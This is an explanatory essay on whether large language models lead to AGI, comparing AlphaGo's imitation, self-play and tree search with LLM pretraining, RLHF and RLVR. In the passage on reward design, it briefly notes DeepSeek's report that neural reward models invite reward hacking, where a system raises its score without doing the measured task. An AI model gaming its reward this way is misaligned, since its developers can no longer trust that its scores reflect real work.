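# Are large language models a step towards artificial general intelligence or a detour?

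## What exactly is in dispute?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and then to converse, reason and use software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, which are the most capable AI systems so far. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a long-standing goal of the field, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including learning new work unaided. Some researchers think that developing LLMs further will lead to AGI. Others expect AGI to come from a method that differs from LLMs as much as LLMs differ from AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

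### Networks, weights and scale

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Numbers representing the input enter the first layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights, also called parameters, hold everything the network has learned. Training sets them, so nobody writes them by hand. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

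A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The layers of most current models follow a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers freeze the weights once training ends, so a conversation can give the model new information but doesn't change its weights.

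Scaling means using more weights, data and computation while keeping the basic method. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Scaling became attractive because it reduces prediction error in a regular way. The error falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by roughly the same fraction. Much of the argument is about which abilities will come with the lower error, which the curve can't be used to predict.

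In practice, "scaling" also includes a good deal of invention. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these factors increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. The algorithmic gains, which come from a stream of mostly small improvements in method, contribute nearly as much as the other two factors combined (3.75-fold).

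GPT-3 could fairly be called a mere text predictor, as sceptics often describe language models, but a reasoning model of 2026 has also gone through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In the main variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem in mathematics or code, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful approach more likely. The model learns to write out long working before it answers. An agent is such a model run in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, a computer runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses its next step. Genewein and colleagues list some of what such runs have produced, including two texts that did not exist beforehand for a model to imitate: a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a translation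 of a 500,000-line program into another programming language, completed in under two weeks.

The older description is still partly true. These systems emit one token at a time. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer, most of what they know still comes from human-made data, mainly text. One of the real disagreements is how much the later training adds to that knowledge.

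### Which AGI?

Whether language models lead to AGI depends largely on how demanding a definition of AGI one uses. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a fairly low standard with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, uses a similar standard of median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already beat people at many things, the first system to meet such a standard would be superhuman in much of what it did.

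Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Doing most tasks or matching the median person would not be enough, because that range includes what the most inventive scientists can do.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AGI to come from algorithms similar to the brain's, offers a practical test in *Foom & Doom 1*: an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human intervention. People, alone or in groups, manage such things without help from any higher intelligence, whereas the AI systems Byrnes had in view could do pieces of the work only if someone kept assigning the next one. Translating the program was impressive, but a person chose that task. A founder has to decide what to do and, over several years, learn a business that did not exist when the company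 began.

The median human would fail Byrnes's test. A system could therefore be AGI by Legg's standard and nowhere near it by Byrnes's, and both could turn out to be right about language models while appearing to contradict each other. (The test also measures some things besides intelligence, such as whether banks and customers will deal with a company that no person runs.)

Survey forecasts of AGI depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labor, a similar-sounding target, was 2116, 69 years later. Even with the definition fixed, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to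 fifteen years. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the lack of consensus on the term as one of six traps that make it harder for researchers to set worthwhile goals.

The disagreement goes beyond definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

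### Four positions

The boldest view, which now has few defenders in its pure form, is that language models need only more scale. *Position* (2026), a paper that itself favors systems of cooperating agents, traces this view to a 2022 DeepMind paper by Scott Reed and colleagues, who expected a broadly capable and adaptable agent to come from "scaling data, compute and parameters". It also cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed in the chatbots of the day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued from the trend, suggesting in a remark collected in *AGI, ASI, A\*I* that one "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing". But the rate alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from new methods, and the leading laboratories have added many new methods.

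A larger group thinks language models will suffice with additions. The usual candidates are lasting memory, learning that continues after release, more reliable planning, and teams of agents. Hassabis is close to this view but not committed to it. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he says existing techniques might "just scale up" to AGI "with some innovation", and gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. He has also described DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation.

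A third position is that language models will help to find or build something different, which then becomes AGI. The well-known 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts AI agents taking over AI research. Genewein and colleagues treat new paradigms and AI-assisted research as separate routes to more powerful systems, but expect progress on one route to speed up the others. Almost everybody accepts a weak version of this position, in which language models are useful for research. The dispute is over whether the models will discover the next paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to be a useful research tool, like PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks, but no more expects them to make that discovery than he would expect PyTorch to.

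The fourth position is that language models divert money and talent from the real path to AGI. TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the vast investments in scaling were misplaced. François Chollet, co-author of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, has said that language models delayed AGI. The textbook gives one reason to think so. It describes maintaining these models as a "game of whack-a-mole", in which more than 25,000 full-time workers patch failures one by one without fixing the underlying weakness. To establish this position, its holders have to show that language models fall short and also, which is much harder, that the people and money would otherwise have gone to something better. Investors drawn to AI by chatbots have since put over $1 billion into each of two companies that aim to go beyond language models.

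Well-known quotations fit these positions less neatly than headlines suggest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, this rejects only the first position, and Hassabis could partly agree with it. LeCun's wider program goes further, proposing a system that predicts abstract summaries instead of words or pixels, and a second system that learns from the results of its own actions.

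Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He is claiming that new ideas are needed, which leaves open whether the result would still be a language model.

Byrnes argues more clearly that no added data, RLVR or surrounding software will turn language models into the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind. But someone who thinks language models are a detour can still be glad of it, as Byrnes is, who hopes that the search for the alternative keeps failing until safety research has caught up.

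Others decline to choose. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who dismissed language models as toys until about 2021, argues for very wide error bars. He would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if progress plateaued.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The most cited evidence of expert doubt comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report, and AAAI surveyed its wider community to accompany it. In the survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

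The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were at most a small part of the sample. News reports, including Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, gave the result as 76% of 475, but probably fewer people answered the AGI question. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and just over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figure may well come from a self-selected part of the sample.

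The question's wording matters more than the arithmetic. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, a narrower category than AAAI asked about. The question was also about scaling, so a researcher who expects language models with a good memory to become AGI could honestly have ticked "very unlikely". "Unlikely" can also mean a one-in-five chance, which is high for something this important. The result counts heavily against the first of the four positions, as of early 2025, but gives little help in choosing among the other three.

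Gizmodo also reports survey results that bear more directly on whether LLMs are a diversion. In the survey, 79% of respondents said that public perceptions of AI did not match reality, 90% said the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% of those agreed that hype drives the direction of research. This is evidence that researchers feel hype is steering their field, but it doesn't show whether the field is being steered away from AGI.

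All these answers predate the proofs and large software projects of 2026. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a newer survey, in which panel members chose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Their choices do not show whether they expected the progress to come from language models, from their successors or from both.

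### New paradigm or improvement?

Some of the remaining disagreement is about where one method ends and another begins. A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, and three things identify it: what the system learns from, what its training asks it to do, and how its abilities grow. Between AlphaGo and GPT-3 all three changed. When the transformer took over from an older design, the LSTM, the text and the task stayed the same, so that was an improvement, and a large one. (Byrnes notes that the two designs do not even follow the same scaling curve.)

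RLVR is hard to classify. The model now learns partly from its own attempts, is trained to produce correct answers instead of likely words, and improves with practice. On a strict reading, that is a new paradigm, but hardly anyone calls it one because the process starts from a network already trained on a large amount of human text. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that language models had reached a plateau, shortly before RLVR produced the first reasoning models. Believers took this as proof that there had been no plateau. A sceptic could answer that scaling was indeed no longer enough, and that progress continued because of a new idea.

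*Strong AI isn't here yet* (2017), an essay from before the era of large language models, set a much higher bar for what counts as a breakthrough. It predicted that human-level AI, if it came within a century or so, would need a conceptual breakthrough on the scale of neural networks themselves or of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight. It counted new network designs such as the LSTM as minor advances. By that measure the transformer is also minor, and RLVR probably is too. If a language model reached AGI with a few more additions of that size, the essay would be wrong. Someone with a lower bar could conclude from the same events that AGI had required three new paradigms.

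Genewein and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly enough to include research on continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the initial training) and on agents built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change in response to actions. LeCun presents world models as the core of a replacement for the current paradigm. If a system built around a world model became AGI, both sides could therefore say they had been right.

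The three criteria help settle such a case. Suppose a future system updates its weights every day on the job. If most of its competence still comes from pretraining on human text, the daily learning is an improvement to a language model. But if it could start from random weights and become competent through its own experience, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI, it belongs to a new paradigm, even if its makers still call it a language model. Hassabis's one or two missing ideas could turn out to be either an improvement to language models or a new paradigm.

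## How were AlphaGo and language models trained, and what do they share?

AlphaGo and language models were trained in partly similar ways, although AlphaGo played only Go and a language model will attempt almost anything a person can put into words. In both cases, developers first trained a neural network to predict what people did, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at the task itself. DeepMind soon rebuilt AlphaGo without the first step, which is the one most like a language model's training, so the similarity depends partly on the version of AlphaGo.

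### AlphaGo in 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Chess has about 10¹²⁴ by the same estimate. No computer can search every possible game, and it is hard to tell who is ahead halfway through a game of Go.

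*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of neural network used in AlphaGo. A policy network picks out moves worth considering, and a value network estimates who is winning without playing the game to the end.

The policy network began as an imitator. Its data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. For each position s, the network gives every legal move a probability, and training shifted the weights to raise the probability of the move a that the human had chosen:

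change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(a | s)

The gradient is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest, and ∝ means "in proportion to". On positions it had not seen before, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also built a much cruder predictor that was right only 24.2% of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

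Next came self-play. A copy of the imitator played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which took one day on 50 graphics processors. The result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training rule became

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

Only the factor z is new. It makes the network more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. A blunder in a won game also becomes more likely, but over many games, good moves appear more often on the winning side. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation. Without any lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

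The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorized them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognizing the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

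Tree search puts these parts together during a match. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, and in each one it walks down a tree of possible continuations. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average result, from −1 to +1, of the simulations so far that went through the move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The Q term favors moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

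Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.4, 79 visits and an average result of 0.2, so its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 80 = 0.25 and its total is 0.45. Move B has a lower probability of 0.05 and a lower average of 0.1, but the search has tried it only four times. Its bonus is 5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.5 and its total is 0.6, so the search tries it next. If three more visits leave B's average unchanged, its bonus drops to about 0.32 and the search goes back to A.

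At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with the value network and also has the fast, crude predictor play the game out to the end. It averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

This search used the original policy network, trained to imitate human players, not the version improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues found that the search played worse with the improved version, even though that version was the stronger player on its own, presumably because people choose a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, points out that reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the finished program only indirectly, by producing the games used to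 train the value network.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match, although Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. A later version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

### Taking out the human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games. It starts from random weights and uses a single network to produce both a set of move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result for each position. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) before every move.

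The search visits some moves more than others, and the shares of visits form a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a much better guide than p. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Reducing (z − v)² pulls the estimate towards the actual winner. The other term is the imitation rule again, except that the network now copies its own search instead of a human expert. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network something better to copy, and so on.

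After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same method but had started from human games.

DeepMind also tested the value of imitation directly by training an identical network on human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. So in Go, a network that is better at predicting experts can be the weaker player, even fairly early in training.

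The "Zero" in AlphaGo Zero means that it learned without human games, but DeepMind did give it the exact rules of Go. The program could therefore list the legal moves in any position, work out the exact board after each one, and score a finished game without error. It also kept AlphaGo's search and depended on it heavily. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185. Its network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

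Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They removed the features that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and used nearly the same settings for all three games. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, partly because 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generated the training games. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program full of hand-written chess knowledge, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

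### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model's training starts where AlphaGo's did, with prediction. For this first stage, pretraining, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out an objective that amounts to minimizing the loss

−Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

The loss for a token is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. *Planning in LLMs* notes that this is the rule AlphaGo used to imitate human moves, applied to tokens instead. But the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a training report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 33 trillion tokens, about a million times the number of positions in AlphaGo's human games.

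After pretraining, a language model continues text, which is not always what its user wants. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. According to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), developers added the later training stages largely because models that did well on benchmarks often failed to follow explicit instructions.

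The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which the model trains on dialogues where an assistant answers well. The loss is the same as before, but it counts only the tokens of the answer. This stage takes little data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 0.6 billion tokens of demonstrations, or one demonstration token for about every 6,700 pretraining tokens. That is enough to teach a model to take its turn in a conversation, but most of what it knows has to come from pretraining.

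Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then deals with qualities that are easier to recognize than to demonstrate. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves and needs no reward model.)

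The reward model is only loosely comparable to AlphaGo's value network. *Planning in LLMs* compares them because both score something unfinished or hard to judge. But the value network predicts who will win a game, which can be checked when the game ends, whereas a reward model predicts an opinion, often not a human one. To score helpfulness for its R1 model, for example, DeepSeek had an earlier language model compare each pair of answers four times.

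### Reward from a checker

In RLVR, the checking program takes the place of the reward model. The best-documented early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The training method, called GRPO, turns the rewards into "advantages":

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

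If one of ten answers to a mathematics problem is correct, and it earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.1. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.1) / 0.3, or about −0.33.

The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer, with a weight of 3, and lowers the probability of every token in the nine wrong answers, with a weight of one third each. Two other terms keep the update small. One limits how much the training objective can improve from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalizes differences from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long run.

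This formula gives rare successes a large advantage. If nine of the ten answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.33, and the wrong one −3. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This rule is very close to AlphaGo's 2016 self-play rule, with A in place of z. Both apply the final result equally to every step that led to it, so training reinforces a wrong step in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. In a second round of training, DeepMind also subtracted the value network's estimate from z, which is the counterpart of subtracting the mean. A win from a winning position therefore counted for less than a win from a losing one.

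DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on demonstrations. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working and answer in the required places, but the working could contain anything. It wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update. Over 10,400 updates, that came to about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

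On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers brought it to 86.7%. The working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward asked for length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent as the model went back over its steps. (Whether such training creates abilities or mostly brings out what pretraining had already put there is a separate dispute.)

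R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back imitation, starting with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning with a checker. Next, the model generated many answers, and DeepSeek combined the best with other material to make about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. Much of what the model imitated in this round was therefore its own best work. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the checker with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

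The 2026 reports describe training in a similar order but with more branches. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then merged them into one general model by "on-policy distillation", in which the general model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would give each token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning. It then learned from demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

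### Betker's shared recipe

In *The Paradigm*, the engineer James Betker (2025) argues that the great AI successes of the past decade all began by learning from large amounts of data, through imitation or prediction, and then used reinforcement learning to train the system for a particular goal. His list includes AlphaGo, AlphaStar (which played the video game StarCraft II), VPT (Minecraft), OpenAI Five (Dota 2), AlphaFold (the structure of proteins) and ChatGPT.

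Betker also explains why it works to train by imitation first and reinforcement learning second. An imitator learns what competent people do in the situations they get into. Sooner or later it makes a mistake they would not have made, and then it has few examples to follow. Reinforcement learning lets the system make its own mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them. If this explanation is right, we would expect behavior like R1-Zero's "wait".

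The description of imitation followed by reinforcement learning is accurate for AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the similarity extends to their update rules. But it doesn't fit every system on the list. Betker concedes in a footnote that AlphaFold 2 used no reinforcement learning, only a related technique that filters a model's outputs and trains on the good ones. OpenAI Five fits even less well, because OpenAI trained it by self-play from random weights, without human games. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning is evidently a good way to build strong systems, but it was not the best way in Go, where DeepMind got better results with AlphaGo Zero, which is missing from the list, by removing the imitation stage.

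Betker expects the recipe to spread to any task where the model can interact with the world in enough detail and its success can be measured reliably. Both conditions are hard to meet, but Go met them from the start, so it makes the recipe look easier to apply elsewhere than it is.

### Where the likeness fails

Language models resemble the AlphaGo of 2016 much more than they resemble AlphaGo Zero, mainly because of search. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better set of probabilities to copy at every move, whereas a language model in ordinary RLVR gets one number at the end. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an episode in which Jang, a robotics researcher, explains how to rebuild AlphaGo with modern tools, the host says that training has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, a problem that AlphaGo's search avoids. Long written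 reasoning lets a model try several approaches before it answers, which is a kind of search, but it doesn't produce a corrected target for each step. DeepSeek-V4's distillation does supply a target for every token, but those targets come from specialist models that the company has already trained, not from a search that improves along with the student.

Search of this kind needs a simulator, and the rules of Go give a program a perfect one. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* asks where the improvement comes from in any system that is supposed to improve by itself. AlphaZero can improve through computation alone, because everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules, so more computation can keep producing new and correct information about the game. A language model that goes over its own text may reach its best answer more quickly, but it gains no facts about the outside world.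 Mathematics and programming lie in between, because a proof checker or a compiler gives exact answers about a very large space of possibilities, whereas no program can work out with similar certainty how a customer will react to a price rise.

The reward in Go is also unambiguous. Human players end a game by agreeing on who owns which territory, but Go programs use a stricter scoring rule that a computer can apply without judgment. DeepSeek had good reason to want a similarly clear reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural reward models invite reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The company kept such models out of its reasoning training and used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. Self-play also keeps games close and their results informative, because the opponent improves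 at the same rate as the player. With a fixed set of mathematics problems, once the model answers a question correctly every time, the advantages are zero and the question no longer helps train it.

Imitating people matters more for language models than it did for AlphaGo. AlphaGo imitated people playing one game, and DeepMind could drop the human data because a Go program can learn from scratch. Even when two programs play at random, the game ends and one of them wins, so they can learn from the very first game. A language model with random weights produces gibberish. It would practically never hit on a correct proof, so every answer in the group would score 0 and the update would do nothing. R1-Zero's name is therefore a little misleading, since the model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began.

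Pretraining makes imitation hard to remove from language models, but it also makes them general. It covers law, cookery, chemistry and computer code at once, and later training can draw on all of it. Betker reports that models trained to think hard about mathematics and programming also do much better on tests in law, biology and economics. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games, but DeepMind had to train a new network from scratch for each, and the one that played chess could not play Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged the wider problem in *AlphaZero*, an article for general readers, writing that systems with a highly developed skill often failed when the task changed even slightly.

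## What does the comparison with AlphaGo imply about the next paradigm?

After the match against Lee Sedol, people who wanted to show how far AI had come pointed to AlphaGo. Now they point to language models. An argument about the future of AI starts from this change:

1. AlphaGo was once the leading example of progress in AI.
2. The systems that took its place differ from it in their data, their generality, the source of their ability and their use.
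3. Language models are now the leading example.
4. Whatever takes their place may therefore differ from them just as much.

In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang calls the early breakthroughs "profound" and says they helped draw him into the field. *AGI Progress Report*, an older letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says some people took AlphaGo and Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion, for signs of stronger AI than they were. It compares this with the speculation about AGI that language models prompted.

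The argument has no single origin. Its clearest published version is *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page goes through AlexNet (the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012), AlphaGo and AlphaZero, then GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It suggests that AI may need another insight of that kind, but that current models could also quietly cross the threshold without one. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show that obstacles don't hold the field up for long, so they don't need to say how different the next system would be. The fourth step of the argument requires a claim about that difference, which makes it harder to defend.

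### The two systems side by side

| | AlphaGo in 2016 | Language models in 2026 | What a similar step might bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Human games of Go, then its own games | An enormous amount of human writing, then its own attempts at problems | Long experience of acting in the world |
| Generality | One game | Almost any task a person can put into words | Any job, including those nobody has written about |
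| Source of ability | Tree search guided by neural networks | Knowledge from pretraining, improved by reinforcement learning | Learning the work while doing it |
| Use | Exhibition matches | A tool to which people give tasks | Running a project for years and choosing the tasks |

The last column is guesswork, but we can make some of it more definite. For every human position AlphaGo learned from, DeepSeek-V4 learned from about a million tokens. Another millionfold increase would require 3.3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. If everyone alive speaks about 16,000 words a day, humanity would have to talk for more than 500 years to produce that many. So an increase of that size can't come from more human language. It would require a different kind of data, most plausibly records of what happens when the system itself acts.

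In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant to illustrate the difference in where ability comes from. A person who takes over a restaurant learns to run it by running it. Byrnes expects people to say that a language model would learn through a project in which developers collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners for fine-tuning, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. No restaurant owner has ever prepared in either way. A system as far beyond language models as they are beyond AlphaGo would start work without this preparation, probably do badly at first, and improve from there. Another commenter agrees that the difference is real but doubts it matters much, because AIs may one day do such preparation themselves, and people might well do it too if they could learn a skill once and copy it to everyone.

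AlphaGo had almost no practical use beyond giving professional players some new ideas, and DeepMind retired it in 2017. ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed from the GPT-3 line, became the fastest-growing consumer application of all time, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A second increase in practical use as large as this is harder to imagine, though an AI that passed Byrnes's company test would probably qualify.

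Language models are no advance on AlphaGo in one important respect, since neither keeps learning while in use. DeepMind fixed AlphaGo's weights before the match in Seoul, much as developers fix a language model's weights before release, so nothing Lee Sedol did in the first game could change how the program played the second. A successor that kept learning during use would differ from both.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher and cognitive scientist, drew a different contrast in September 2026. He said that AlphaGo does not play like a human, while language models work by reproducing human patterns. The first AlphaGo began by learning from human games, so his description better fits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. But even the first version could depart from human play. For its most famous move, the 37th of the second game against Lee Sedol, the network trained to imitate human players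 put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, and the search chose it anyway.

Language models have also moved away from pure reproduction. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, expected improvements in reinforcement learning for language models to be the next big thing in AI. On a task such as making a program run faster, the reward is clear and a model could keep improving for a very long time. Sanfilippo wrote that there had been no equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 yet, but the forced Navier–Stokes proof is now a reasonable candidate. Bach's contrast is therefore sharper between AlphaGo Zero and a language model that has only been pretrained than between the first AlphaGo and a reasoning model.

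### How far one case can go

The inference from AlphaGo to the next paradigm rests on a single historical change. If someone starts with no idea how often a new leading system breaks radically with the old one, and then learns of this case, Laplace's rule of succession, (radical changes + 1) / (all changes + 2), gives a 2/3 chance that the next change will also be radical. That estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The underlying frequency remains very uncertain, with a 90% probability that it lies between 22% and 97%.

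More cases would help, and AlexNet is an obvious one to add, but AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 have a lot in common. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, the type AlexNet had made famous. Ilya Sutskever helped design AlexNet, was an author of the first AlphaGo paper, and co-founded OpenAI, which built GPT-3. The list also leaves out the years without a landmark system. People remember a system as a landmark because it was surprising, so a list of landmarks makes the field look as if it starts afresh every few years.

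A bigger problem with the words "took its place" in the second step is that language models did not descend from AlphaGo. The Google researchers who designed the transformer were working on machine translation, and the work that led to GPT-3 would probably have gone ahead even if nobody had taught a computer to play Go. The two lines of research existed side by side, and after 2016 the less famous one moved ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says this happened because systems like MuZero (DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, which learned a model of each game instead of receiving the rules) turned out not to be very useful for the tasks people cared about, so language models outcompeted them. If the next change goes the same way, an early form of the successor may already exist in a project that few people are watching.

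Reinforcement learning and language models were later combined. *The Second Half*, an essay on the direction of AI research, lists the ingredients of the current recipe as massive language pretraining, scale, and reasoning combined with acting. It explains them in terms of reinforcement learning and uses AlphaGo as its example of a superhuman system. AlphaGo's kind of learning had lacked broad prior knowledge, which pretraining supplied. Part of the approach that language models had supposedly replaced therefore became a stage in their training. A future paradigm could incorporate language models in the same way, which would make it hard to say whether it had replaced them.

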